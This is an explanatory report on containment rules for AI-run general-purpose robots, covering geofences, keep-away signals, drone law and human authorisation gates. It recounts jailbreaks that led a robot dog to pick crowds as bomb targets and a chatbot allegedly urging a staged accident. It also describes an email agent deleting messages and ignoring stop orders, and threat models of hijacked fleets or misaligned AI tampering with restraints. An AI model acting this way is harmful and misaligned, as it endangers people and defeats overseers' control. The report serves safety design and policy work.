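# Containment requirements for general-purpose robots run by frontier AI

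## Why general-purpose robots raise a containment question

A general-purpose robot is designed to do many kinds of physical tasks in many places. Humanoids are the best-known example. Developers now use large AI models to run these robots, and the term "frontier robotic AI" refers to such a robot together with the most capable models that plan or control its actions. Containment requirements are rules that would limit what the robot and its models can do together.

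Researchers and legislators have suggested limits on where a robot may go, what it may do without a person's approval, what it may connect to, and whether it may change itself or run manufacturing. They have also asked for a reliable way to shut the robot down and for records that nobody can alter unnoticed. These ideas come from separate policy papers, engineering standards and laws. Some already bind the makers or users of particular machines, such as drones, while others have not been put into practice. People propose them for general-purpose robots partly because of how these robots now work.

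### From an instruction to a movement

For decades a robot's software did one thing. Engineers built one policy (a rule that maps sensor readings to motor commands) for stitching wounds and another for climbing stairs, according to *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a 2026 white paper from the Physical AI Safety Institute, a new American nonprofit. In late 2023 companies began spending billions of dollars on a different approach, the robot foundation model, a large model that is trained on images, text and robot data and turns instructions and sensor input into plans or movements.

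Google's current system has two such models. The first, Gemini Robotics ER 2, does the planning. Google DeepMind (2026) describes it as a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and puts out text, and says it can plan tasks lasting several minutes. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the planner hands movement to a second model and can also call outside tools such as web search. The second model, a vision-language-action model, takes camera images and an instruction and puts out movement commands. A motion controller, which is conventional software running below both models, turns each command into motor currents and keeps the robot steady between commands.

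The Physical AI Safety Institute describes a common way to build the action model from an existing vision-language model. A vision-language model generates text by choosing from a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers reassign the tokens it uses least, so that each represents a small movement. Then they record people steering a robot by remote control through many tasks, and train the model further until it outputs the same movements as the person when given the same pictures and request. The institute adds that the finished model keeps some general knowledge from its earlier training. How that knowledge combines with the new vocabulary of movements remains poorly understood.

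Other designs differ more from a language model. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, uses a separate component to generate short stretches of movement. It can work in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, in the 2026 post that launched the research lab Convergent Robotics, credit this ability to a broad mixture of training data as well as to the web-trained model inside π0.5.

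Where these parts run affects how they can be restrained. The motion controller has to be on the robot because a walking machine cannot wait for a distant server before correcting its balance. A planner can tolerate some delay, and Google offers ER 2 through its online developer services. The action model is moving onto the robot. Google DeepMind released a version that runs there in June 2025, citing network delay and unreliable connections. LG and Nvidia plan a humanoid for early 2027 that will use Nvidia's Jetson Thor chips and GR00T foundation model, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid Robots, a new Gemini and OpenAI’s house of disorder*.

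A chatbot company can refuse requests, watch for abuse and withdraw a model because the model stays on the company's servers. A developer loses much of that control once a copy of its model runs on a robot in somebody's garage. The Physical AI Safety Institute expects on-board computing to make robot models harder to secure against hackers and malicious users.

### What robots can do in late 2026

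The same white paper puts published success rates for robot foundation models at about 80–90% in controlled tests and predicts more failures outside the laboratory. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) explains that even a much higher rate would be a problem, because a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. It also points to mechanical hands, which fall far short of human ones, and to disturbances as ordinary as a strong wind.

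A humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 2026 in 50 minutes 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record. Barez (2026) notes in *AI robots can go rogue* that it followed a pre-mapped track in its own lane, with a support crew behind. Handling unfamiliar objects is harder for robots. Alt and colleagues cite tests in which models trained on large and varied robot datasets still failed at object-handling tasks they had not seen before.

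Estimates of humanoid robot numbers vary by source. Rachman and colleagues put the 2024 figure at roughly 2,500. For 2025, Fortune (2026) cites the research firm Omdia's figure of more than 13,000 shipped, while Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a higher count. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000 and TechNode (2026) reported about 19,100. Counterpoint's total for the first nine months of 2026 passed 38,000, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), a Russian news report from December. Adding these figures mixes different trackers, but gives roughly 55,000 humanoids in under three years, compared with about 5 million industrial robots in use.

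The trackers also disagree about what the humanoids do. IDC (2026) put more than 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Counterpoint Research put manufacturing at 13% and logistics at 5% in the first half of 2026. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70%, which may contradict the other figures less than it seems to, since a robot that greets shoppers is in commercial use. According to Vedomosti, Counterpoint's analyst still described factory and warehouse work as mainly experimental in December, though one Chinese maker's pharmacy robots had moved from a pilot into daily operation.

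### Four causes of harm

Accidents are the most familiar cause of harm. Nobody intends them, but the robot misjudges a scene or a part fails. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table. The paper, which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS published as *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action*, attributes some accidents to what roboticists call the reality gap, where a model trained in simulation operates in a room unlike the simulated ones. Accidents can also happen without a collision. Alt and colleagues imagine a robot that hands a knife to a toddler.

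An owner can also misuse a robot, either by telling it to do harm or by retraining its model to stop refusing such instructions. Retraining is easier if the robot carries a copy of the model on board.

Hijacking gives an outsider the owner's control over a robot. Attackers may get in through a network connection or a software update, and researchers have also misdirected robots by changing only what their cameras saw. Robots of the same make tend to share flaws, so a single flaw can let an attacker take over a whole fleet, while a malicious owner can misuse only their own robots.

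The remaining cause is misalignment, in which a model pursues something its operators did not intend, with no attacker involved. Evidence of this in robots is thin. In a white paper, the Physical AI Safety Institute cites a lawsuit over Google's Gemini chatbot, which allegedly told a user to stage a destructive accident at a storage unit at Miami airport. The man gave up waiting for the truck he was supposed to destroy and went home. The institute argues that if a robot had been in his place, no human reluctance would have stood in the way. It also concedes that the exchange grew out of a long conversation, and that it knows of no evidence that current language models pursue such goals unprompted.

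A remedy for one cause can be useless against another. Better training should reduce accidents and some misuse, but it does nothing once a hijacker has replaced the model. A robot that accepts only updates with the maker's cryptographic signature will reject the hijacker's software but still install a faulty update from the maker. A locked steel door that the robot cannot open works against all four causes.

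### What standards for caged machines cover

Robot safety standards were first developed for factories, where a robot repeated the same programmed path all day. Engineers who could map an arm's path could limit its risk with a cage or a laser tripwire, as Barez describes. The main international standards still follow this pattern. ISO 10218, for industrial robots, covers risk assessment, protective controls and stopping functions. ISO 13482, for service robots, adds requirements for reliable sensors and for checking decisions against more than one sensor.

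Alt and colleagues characterise existing rules as mechanical, designed to prevent collisions above a critical force. Most work that involves touching things therefore still needs a safety fence, which is awkward for a household robot that touches things all day. Force limits also leave out most of what could go wrong. A gripper can hand a child a knife while staying within its limit, and that limit is the same regardless of who gave the instruction or whether the robot is running the model its maker installed.

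Perlo and colleagues point to cybersecurity standards that bear on hijacking, but the ones they single out cover road vehicles. Self-driving cars are a poor guide to general-purpose robots because their safety depends largely on avoiding contact on roads with known rules. Perlo and colleagues give more weight to the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which requires that a machine not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". A welding arm has a defined task, but a general-purpose robot is sold on its ability to work without one. They find no process yet that could certify such a robot as safe, and they doubt that laboratories used to testing materials and locking mechanisms could supply one.

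### When safety training meets a body

Makers of language models build guardrails by training the models to refuse harmful requests and adding filters around them. Barez and American colleagues tested whether these guardrails hold when the model controls a robot. Barez reports that the robots rejected bluntly malicious commands, but that the researchers got past the refusals using only typed text. In one trial, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds of people as places for an explosive device. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), which presents a paper by the group in *Science Robotics*, concludes that alignment work on chatbots does not carry over to robots.

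The Physical AI Safety Institute describes a separate experiment in which Claude, a language model from Anthropic, photographed confidential material while steering a robot. The user had asked for it without using any trickery. According to the white paper, the same model refuses to give away a user's secrets in text.

These reports establish that guardrails can fail on real machines, but not how often they do. Barez, Robey and Perlo, with others, wrote both the *Science Robotics* paper and the NeurIPS paper, so the two papers' agreement should not count as independent confirmation.

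Their explanation is that robot safety depends on context. A chatbot can refuse to give a bomb recipe no matter who asks, but a list of forbidden requests does not help much with a robot, because pouring boiling water is the same movement over a mug and over a child's hand.

### What containment means

Containment means limiting what a system is able to do, regardless of its model's instructions or goals. Safety training makes the model less likely to choose a harmful action, and containment reduces the harm if it chooses one anyway. For example, a robot whose motors are too weak to break a bone still can't break one after a hijacker takes over its software.

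The closest match to this definition in the policy literature is in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (September 2025) published by the American research organisation RAND. They borrow the principle of least functionality from cybersecurity. A designer gives a robot only the hardware and software its job requires, and anyone who wants to add a capability has to justify it. They give the example of a hacked Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, which can do much less damage than a hacked humanoid. Barez reaches a similar conclusion from the failed guardrails and asks for safety layers that "don't depend on the AI being right".

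A robot that can pour boiling water into a mug can also pour it on someone's hand. A fixed limit on force or speed would not prevent one without the other, and a limit tight enough to prevent every scald would also stop the robot from making tea. Within the limits that containment sets, people therefore still depend on the model's judgement. This is presumably why the *Science Robotics* paper, as Penn Engineering reports, calls for several defences at once, including explicit rules for the model, checks at multiple stages of the system and training data about safety.

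A robot may also be able to reach its own restraints. One with good hands might unscrew a safety relay, which a chatbot cannot do. Alt and colleagues see this as a reason to expect that safety mechanisms mounted on the robot will be hard to secure against tampering.

### The case for acting early

In the most alarming argument, Vermeer and colleagues warn that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it easier to break into robots and would let one attacker direct many of them at once, with each adapting to its surroundings. By AGI they mean AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. They count self-driving cars and drones as robots, so by their definition millions already exist, all containing software that outsiders might break into. The harm would depend on what the hijacked robots can do, and general-purpose robots can do the most. They compare the result to an insider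 threat, because the robots are already in homes or industrial plants and people trust them. The attacker might be an individual stalking a victim through a hijacked robot or, at the extreme, a hostile state or a misaligned AI attacking infrastructure.

Their worst case is a robot that combines mobility, dexterous manipulation, and enough onboard computing to run an AGI model. Mobility gets the robot to a target, and hands let it use whatever it finds there. They say onboard computing matters because a robot without the hardware for a large model is less useful to an attacker with AGI. It probably also matters because a robot carrying its own model can keep working after somebody cuts the network.

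All three depend heavily on hardware. An update cannot give a robot better fingers or a larger processor, so the paper's warning that millions of robots may be one software update away from serving an adversary applies only to robots that leave the factory with more capable hardware than their software yet uses. An inspector could look for such robots before they are sold.

Robots of late 2026 do not meet the full test. They can walk, but their hands are poor. Models do run on board, but Google DeepMind describes its on-board model as its most efficient of the kind, which does not mean it is the most capable. Even for robots that would meet the test, Vermeer and colleagues do not propose a general ban, because the capabilities that meet the test also make a robot valuable. They suggest careful regulation, with bans in some sensitive settings.

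Perlo and colleagues raise wider and mostly less dramatic concerns. They sort the risks into physical, informational, economic and social categories and check each against American, British and EU policy. The gaps they consider most serious are the lack of certification for robots that move freely among people, the shortage of reliable tests of robot behaviour, and vague rules on monitoring after sale. They recommend that national bodies certify such robots before deployment and suggest that the law could then confine each robot to the settings its maker declared.

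*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains why testing an AI model before release may not cover most of the risks of using it to run a robot. It uses the term embodiment gain for the abilities a model acquires when somebody connects it to sensors and motors. The developer tested a model that could only give information, but the customer has one that can act physically. A false statement or a successful jailbreak (an input that gets a model past its refusals) can then lead to an injury. The paper treats this as a problem that may become prominent in the coming years and calls for rules on whole systems to complement tests of the model.

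The two groups founded in 2026 add reasons for urgency. According to the Physical AI Safety Institute, companies have raised over $18.7 billion to build these AI models, while to its knowledge almost no funding is dedicated to their safety. The institute is seeking donations for that work. Alt and colleagues stress that people can intervene in a fleet only slowly. A company can roll back a chatbot in its own data centre, but to shut down or reconfigure robots it may have to send people to warehouses, hospitals and private homes. A permanent connection to every robot would speed this up, but it would also give attackers a way in and raise privacy concerns. Several containment proposals face this trade-off, because closing a robot to outsiders also makes it harder for its rightful controllers to reach.

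### The sceptical view

Today's robots look too limited for the larger scenarios, and some of the best evidence comes from people who worry about the risks. The Physical AI Safety Institute accepts that it would be easier today for frontier AI systems to get people to act for them than to control a robot. Perlo and colleagues list finite batteries, limited on-board processing and restricted movement as natural constraints on risk that give designers time. Some 55,000 humanoids, many of them used as entertainers, guides and teaching aids, would provide little force for an insurrection.

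A related objection applies to the worked example in the RAND paper. Vermeer and colleagues describe a coordinated attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach in which most of the machines are drones, autonomous road vehicles and locomotives. The example supports the claim that hijacked machines could be dangerous in large numbers, but it gives less support to the claim that humanoids are what would make the danger catastrophic.

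The usual reply is that the limits on robots are easing. Rachman and colleagues report that Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, now expects robots in daily life within five to ten years. He says that three years ago he would have answered "Probably not in my lifetime". Perlo and colleagues add that AI may eventually help design better hardware, which would shorten the delay hardware now causes. Vermeer and colleagues argue that designs and standards cost much less to change while the industry is young than they do later.

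The sceptics have the stronger case on timing for now, at least for mass attacks and robots acting on their own aims. Their argument is weak for accidents and for small-scale misuse and hijacking, because these require only a machine that can walk and carry something. Those smaller harms are the reason to restrain robots already on sale, while the larger scenarios mainly affect what designers should build into the next ones.

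### The proposed restrictions and their legal status

None of these authors proposes the full set of restrictions, and none lists a limit on payments. The laws in the table come from a review by Perlo and colleagues. Most apply to drones or to machinery sold in the EU. "Enacted" means that legislators have adopted a rule, though its duties may not take effect until later.

| Restriction | Who proposes it for robots | Legal status |
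|---|---|---|
| Limits on where a robot may go | Vermeer and colleagues; Perlo and colleagues; Barez | Enacted for machinery in the EU. In force for US drones: a duty to broadcast identity and location, which is not itself a boundary |
| Human approval of consequential actions | Vermeer and colleagues, as human monitoring of hazardous operations | In force for EU drones: a remote pilot answers for each flight |
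| Limits on payments | None of these authors | No law cited |
| Limits on connections, remote commands and updates | Vermeer and colleagues | China has announced rules on remote updates to autonomous vehicles |
| Limits on self-modification | Vermeer and colleagues, for control software that an AI writes or downloads | No specific ban cited |
| Limits on control of manufacturing | Vermeer and colleagues, for hazardous materials; Perlo and colleagues ask whether robots should build robots | No law cited |
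| Hardware-enforced limits | Vermeer and colleagues; Barez | Physical safety requirements enacted for machinery in the EU |
| A working shutdown | Vermeer and colleagues; Barez | Emergency-stop rules enacted for machinery in the EU. In force for UK drones: a safe return to the ground after a failure or lost link |
| Tamper-evident logs | Perlo and colleagues propose recorders, without specifying tamper-evidence | Record-keeping enacted in the EU, for one year under the Machinery Regulation and at least six months under the AI Act |

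## Limits on where a robot may go

A location rule might confine a hospital robot to one ward or keep every robot out of an oil refinery. Where walls and locked doors can't enforce such a rule, the usual tool is a geofence, a boundary on a map that a machine must stay inside or outside.

### How a geofence works

Someone first has to define the boundary. A drone's boundary is a set of coordinates, often with a height limit and the hours when the restriction applies. An indoor robot's boundary could be the outline of a room on a floor plan. When zones overlap, the strictest restriction applies under the European drone standard EN 4709-003, sampled in iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series*.

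The robot estimates its own position, and a monitor repeatedly compares the estimate with the boundary. Fortune (2015) describes an early version of this check from the drone maker DJI. The drone compared its position from satellite navigation with a map of no-fly zones, warned the user when it was near one and would not fly into it.

A more conservative monitor calculates where the robot would come to rest if it began braking now, and acts when that point reaches the boundary. It can slow the robot, stop it or steer it back. Steering back depends on a good position estimate, so a ground robot without one should usually stop.

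If the monitor is part of the same software as the AI model, a hijacker who replaces that software also removes the fence. Running the monitor on a safety controller, a separate and simpler computer that can slow or stop the robot, avoids this. But the controller then needs a position estimate that the hijacker cannot alter, which is harder to arrange than a separate stop circuit.

### Finding the robot's position

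Satellite positioning works almost anywhere outdoors, but general-purpose robots will spend much of their time inside buildings. There they can locate themselves by measuring their distance from radio beacons on the walls, or by using cameras or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) to match their surroundings to a stored map. The position errors below are rough figures for ordinary equipment and vary widely between buildings.

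| Method | Typical error | Use indoors | Resistance to false signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | A few metres under open sky, more beside tall buildings | Poor, because walls and roofs weaken the signal | Low: the signals are faint, and a nearby transmitter can imitate most civilian ones |
| Indoor radio beacons | Tens of centimetres for ultra-wideband radio, often metres for Bluetooth | Good, once somebody has installed and surveyed the beacons | Medium: attackers can jam or relay signals, though cryptographic checks on distance help |
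| Lidar or camera map | Centimetres to tens of centimetres when the robot recognises the place | Good, until somebody rearranges the room | Medium: there is no radio signal to forge, but glass, identical corridors or a deliberately altered scene can mislead the robot |

A robot can also combine positioning methods. If its satellite position jumps 20 metres while its leg sensors register one step, one is wrong, and the monitor can treat the disagreement as a lost position. This check catches a forged satellite signal more easily when the false position jumps than when it shifts a few centimetres at a time.

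### How wide the buffer has to be

A robot that starts braking at the boundary will cross it. The monitor therefore has to act some distance before, and that distance is the buffer:

buffer = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) + position error

The first term is how far the robot travels before it begins to brake, and the second is its braking distance. The last term allows for the robot being closer to the boundary than its position estimate indicates.

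A robot walking at 1.5 m/s, a normal human pace, covers 0.45 metres before braking if its reaction time is 0.3 seconds, and another 0.56 metres while braking if it decelerates at 2 m/s². Adding a position error of 0.5 metres brings the buffer to about 1.5 metres, while an error of 5 metres, which is plausible for a satellite receiver in a street, brings it to about 6 metres.

In a flat, the boundary that matters is mostly the front door, since the walls stop the robot everywhere else. A buffer of 1.5 metres stops the robot from taking a parcel at the door but leaves it most of the flat. A square flat of 50 square metres is about 7 metres on a side, so a buffer of 6 metres would leave the robot only the far end.

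Hospital wards are harder because forbidden and permitted spaces are close together. Suppose a robot may use a corridor 2.5 metres wide but may not enter the side rooms. The smaller buffer leaves it one metre to pass each open doorway, and the larger one leaves it no room to pass. In practice, a hospital would need beacons or a good map, and probably doors as well.

Slowing down helps only if the robot's position estimate is accurate. At 0.3 m/s, the buffer shrinks to about 0.6 metres with the better estimate, so a robot could pass the side rooms at that speed. With the worse estimate, the buffer is still 5.1 metres.

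The formula is also only as reliable as its inputs. Makers often state accuracy as the radius that contains half of all readings. Because the other half fall outside that radius, a fence needs a figure much closer to the worst-case error. A humanoid carrying a heavy box may also need an extra step to stay upright, which lengthens its braking distance.

### Sites that broadcast a keep-away signal

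Vermeer and colleagues suggest that protected sites run radio emitters and that the law require every mobile robot to carry a receiver that responds to them. The robot would not need to know its position. A drone approaching an oil storage depot, for example, would pick up the signal and keep its distance. The same signal might also direct a malfunctioning robot to a place where it can shut down safely. The paper offers this as an example for regulators to examine, not as a finished design.

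The proposed keep-out zones cover a few places that are so vulnerable, or have so many people close by, that the possible damage outweighs anything a robot could contribute there. The proposal would ban even a robot vacuum cleaner from military command centres and the Oval Office, because the risk of spying and sabotage far exceeds the labour saved.

An emitter has some advantages over a map. It works indoors, and the site's owner can switch it on for an afternoon without waiting for every robot to download new data. The boundary it creates is less precise, though, because radio passes through some walls and bounces off others.

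The more serious difficulty is that signals can fail or be forged. If a robot treats the absence of a signal as permission to enter, anyone who jams the signal can let it into the site, but if it treats the absence as a prohibition, it cannot move anywhere without an emitter. A prankster with a transmitter could also forge signals to stop every delivery robot in a street. Cryptographic signatures would prevent simple forgeries, but somebody would have to issue keys to thousands of sites and revoke the stolen ones.

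The receiver also conflicts with another item on the same list, in which Vermeer and colleagues suggest banning wireless reception on mobile robots except from authorised control sources. A keep-away receiver would need an exemption, and it would have to accept nothing more complicated than "stay away", or it would give hackers another way in.

They concede that enforcement would be difficult. Malicious builders would leave the receiver out, some legitimate builders would follow the letter of a rule but not its purpose, and there might be too many robots in use to inspect. A keep-away signal therefore protects a site mainly from ordinary robots that wander or that an attacker has only partly taken over.

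### What regulators require of drones

Drones have the longest record of geofencing of any machine, but most drone law does not require them to block entry to restricted areas automatically. Under the EU's drone regulation (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2025), a small drone of class C1 must have a "geo-awareness" function that warns the pilot of a possible breach of airspace limits, and when the positioning system is too poor for the function to work. Automatic blocking is optional. If the maker includes it, it must not make the drone unsafe to fly, and it must alert the pilot when it has kept the drone out of an area.

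The tests in iTeh Standards' sample text would suit ground robots quite well. The tester flies the drone towards a boundary at full speed, once straight at it and once at an angle of less than 5 degrees, and repeats each test three times. Where the pilot has to respond, they have at least three seconds to do so. In three seconds, a C1 drone at its top speed of 19 m/s can use up 57 metres of the buffer. But the standard sets no reliability requirement for the geo-awareness function, so a drone can pass without evidence of how often the function fails in service.

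The rules for class C6 come much closer to containment. These drones can fly at up to 50 m/s and, according to EUR-Lex, must have a means of preventing them from leaving a volume of airspace that the operator has programmed. The maker must state the margin needed for position error, reaction time and the corrective manoeuvre, which are the three terms of the buffer formula. The pilot must also have a way to end the flight that is independent of both the fence and the automatic flight controls, so a fault in the fence should not prevent the pilot from ending the flight.

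The US Federal Aviation Administration does not require drone makers to block flights in no-fly zones, according to Jalopnik's *DJI Will No Longer Stop You From Flying Your Drone Over Airports*. DJI had blocked them voluntarily since 2013. DJI says it began replacing the blocks with warnings in parts of Europe in January 2024 and in the United States on 13 January 2025. heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* confirms the US change and lists airports, power plants and the White House among the places affected.

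DJI gives several reasons. Regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight and had not made geofencing compulsory in more than a decade. DJI's zones around airports did not always match the FAA's. Pilots with official permission still had to apply to DJI and wait for someone to unlock the drone, and the company says these delays were worst for emergency services. It denies that politics played a part. It also says the system was always educational and never an enforcement tool, which is hard to reconcile with software that stopped drones from entering restricted airspace.

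The complaint about data has independent support. The UK Civil Aviation Authority found discrepancies between official airspace restrictions and the maps in some makers' systems, and said they had contributed to incidents in which pilots unknowingly flew in restricted airspace. New restrictions are a particular problem. Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* reports that a DJI Mini hit a firefighting aircraft over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, despite a temporary flight ban. It quotes a trade site as explaining that a drone can enforce a new ban only if it has been online before take-off to fetch the data.

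DJI's argument does not apply well to autonomous robots. A warning makes sense when a responsible pilot is watching the screen, but to an AI model it is just another input, which a hijacked or misaligned model can ignore. Even human drone pilots can opt out of some warnings, since Parrot (2023), another maker, turns its geo-awareness alerts on by default but lets users switch them off. The C6 rules are a better precedent for autonomous robots, though DJI's experience suggests that any hard block will need accurate maps and a quick way to grant exceptions.

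### Driverless cars and their operating areas

Driverless cars already work under location limits that regulators can change. A developer defines an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its system can drive in, and California ties its permits for driverless cars to that domain. The approach suits a business that can map a city street by street. A maker of household robots would have to do something similar for thousands of private homes, or ask the owners to do it.

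New Californian rules let officials restrict where autonomous vehicles go at short notice. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that local emergency officials may now send makers an electronic order closing an area, for example around a fire. The maker then has two minutes to direct its vehicles inside the area to leave, and no others may enter. If its vehicles don't comply, the DMV may restrict or suspend its permit. Digital Policy Alert dates the emergency provisions to 1 July 2026. The DMV can also restrict where a maker's fleet operates, how many vehicles it runs and how fast they go.

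Here the official sends the closure to the company, which relays it to its cars. A car does not have to judge whether a stranger's radio signal is genuine, as it would with a keep-away emitter. But this method depends on the company and its network link. A car that has lost its connection may never receive the order, and a hijacker who controls the fleet can ignore it. Californian officials also know which few companies to contact. If general-purpose robots came from dozens of makers and some were sold outright to private owners, somebody would first have to compile a list of whom to contact.

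### How far an arm may reach

A robot can stay within its permitted area and still reach for something it shouldn't. Vermeer and colleagues suggest limiting range of motion for some uses. Their example is an elder-care robot whose arms have restricted movement and grip strength so that they don't pinch the person they are lifting.

Software can geofence an arm by defining a box of permitted space around the robot and smaller forbidden zones inside it. Position is easier to determine here because sensors measure the angles of the joints. The controller can use these angles and the lengths of the limbs to calculate where the hand is relative to the body, often to within millimetres.

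The joint sensors give that accuracy only when the limit is relative to the robot's body. They are enough to enforce "Never raise the hand above shoulder height", but "Never reach over the cooker" also requires the robot to know where it is standing, so any error in its estimated position in the room adds to the error in the hand's position. The monitor also needs to track whatever the robot is holding, because one that follows only the hand will miss the far end of a broom.

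### A software envelope that stopped the work

An experiment from April 2026 shows that such limits can fail badly while appearing to work. Researchers studying ways to update robot skills put a software envelope around simulated robot arms to check every command before the arm carried it out. One rule capped speed, another kept the hand inside a box 1.2 metres wide, and a third kept it out of a small zone. A fourth was labelled as a force limit, but it never read any contact force and was actually a second speed limit.

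The researchers ran each of six tasks, such as stacking blocks and fitting a nut on a peg, 50 times with the envelope on and 50 times with it off. In these runs they injected bursts of unsafe commands that drove the arm too fast, towards the edge of its box or sharply downwards. On the five single-arm tasks, the envelope prevented 98.2% to 100% of the violations that the same commands caused without it. In the stacking task, violations fell from 10,072 to zero.

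No robot completed a task with the envelope on, but the robots almost never completed one with it off either, so this result alone is limited evidence of the envelope's effect. Without the envelope, only the two-arm task ever succeeded, in one of 50 runs. Four of the six tasks ran on untrained control software.

The record of blocked commands is much stronger evidence. There were few violations because the arm was hardly moving. Depending on the task, the keep-out rule replaced 75.1% to 100% of commands with an instruction not to move.

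The cause was a badly placed zone, 10 centimetres wide, in the middle of the work area. The software added a safety margin of 8 centimetres on every side, which widened the zone to 26 centimetres and put it across the arm's path. The rule also ignored height, so the arm could not pass over the zone. The margin caused the same problem here as the 6-metre buffer does in the flat.

Another fault in the released code gave the monitor a default position at the origin of the coordinate system, a point the arm never occupied. Because the origin lay inside the forbidden zone, the monitor blocked every command. The result looked perfect because the original evaluation counted violations but not completed tasks.

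On the two-arm task, the envelope removed only 34.9% of violations, and 3,973 remained. The monitor tracked only the first arm's hand, so it could not detect the second arm leaving the permitted space. A humanoid would need checks on both hands, and probably on its elbows, feet and anything it carries.

These results come from one simulator with one faulty configuration, so they are weak evidence of how often real envelopes fail. They do suggest checks that an outside tester should ask for. The paper proposes confirming that the envelope allows a movement known to be safe, and that the position the monitor receives is the robot's real one. A tester could also add the straight and shallow approaches from the drone standard, feed the robot false position signals, and report completed tasks alongside violations.

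### Harm inside the permitted area

Even a perfect geofence does not control what a robot does inside it. The hijacked household robots that worry Vermeer and colleagues would do their harm at home, where a geofence would keep them. The person most exposed to a care robot is the patient it is allowed to approach, and a boundary tight enough to keep the robot away from the patient would also prevent it from providing care.

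A robot can also cause harm beyond its boundary without crossing it. A robot confined to the kitchen can leave the gas on, flood the flat below, throw something out of a window, or send video of the household to a stranger. A thief can also carry the robot out of the building, and a fence that relies on a stored map may then be unable to locate it.

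## Human authorisation for payments and other consequential actions

Requiring a person to approve some actions can reduce the harm a robot does inside its permitted area. An authorisation gate is a component outside the AI model that holds an action until an authorised person or system approves it. AI coding tools already include such gates. For general-purpose robots, they exist mainly in research software and draft specifications. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight but does not specifically require an authorisation gate.

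### How a gate works

Suppose a household robot's model plans to light the gas hob. It sends a request that names the action, the object and the settings. The gate classifies the action, then allows it, blocks it, or requires a person's approval. If approval is required, the gate holds the request until the owner reviews it on a phone, proves their identity with a fingerprint or PIN, and approves or refuses it. The gate passes the command on only if the owner approves.

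Each approval should cover one action and then expire, because an owner who agrees to a lit burner at dinner time has not agreed to one at 3 a.m. The gate can give every request a unique number and a deadline, and the owner's phone can sign both along with the details of the action. If the robot later switches to a different burner, the signature no longer matches, and if it resubmits yesterday's approval, the gate rejects it because the number has already been used.

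People can only approve whole steps, because even lighting a hob takes thousands of small motor commands. The authorisation gate has to hold an action before it begins, since a robot halfway through lifting a full pan can't safely freeze while it waits for approval. Sudden dangers have to be left to the safety controller.

An outside tester can check most of this without studying the model. They can send a command straight to the motion controller, reuse an old approval, change a request after the owner has signed it, and let a request time out. The robot should not act in any of these cases.

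### Why an instruction to ask first is not enough

In late February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, let an AI agent called OpenClaw work on her email. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages in bulk. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

Yue's explanation appears on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier parts of a conversation to fit the amount of text a model can handle at once. The condensed version left out her instruction. She sent three orders to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., but the agent carried on.

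By her account, no attacker was involved and the agent had no hidden aim. Her rule was part of the text the model was processing, and it disappeared. A gate would have stored the rule outside that text. For example, the agent's login could have let it read and label mail but not delete it, with only the gate holding a login that could delete mail. A robot that works all day also accumulates more text and images than its model can keep, so an instruction given in the morning may be gone by the afternoon.

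### Separating the proposal from the permission

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot's software into three parts. The agent interprets the goal and proposes an action. A capability package contains a skill the robot can carry out, such as grasping, and lists the permissions the skill needs, its risk level and how to undo it. The governance layer decides whether that skill may run now.

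The layer can allow a request, deny it, pass it to a person or modify it. Modifying a request can avoid the need to ask the owner. If people are nearby, for instance, the layer can let the robot grasp an object at lower force and speed. A person can approve an action beforehand, take over during it or review it afterwards.

In 1,000 simulated trials, the layer blocked 490 of 507 unauthorised requests and none of the 493 authorised ones. Qin and colleagues caution that the two kinds of request were unusually clearly separated in their simulation. In a separate test, the layer blocked every risky request that lacked human approval. This is evidence that the layer can enforce an approval requirement, but the approvals were random signals generated by the software, so the test did not measure how well a person would use it.

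The paper also proves that no request can bypass the layer, assuming that the motors accept commands only from the layer. On a real robot, engineers have to build that restriction, and attackers will try to break it.

The design suits robots whose planner calls separate, named skills, but not robots in which a single model turns camera images directly into movement, because then there is no named skill to check. Even with a separate planner, the gate may approve "pick up the kettle" without being able to check whether the action model's movements will do that.

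RCAN, a draft protocol for robot commands, describes a more concrete mechanism in *Physical AI Safety*. A configuration file lists the types of action that need a person's approval. A listed command stays pending until someone with the role of owner or higher sends a signed authorisation, and the AI agent cannot raise its own role. The rule can depend on location, so that the robot needs approval to move near people but not along an empty corridor. The protocol can also require proof that the approver is close to the robot, which would stop someone with a stolen phone from approving actions from another city.

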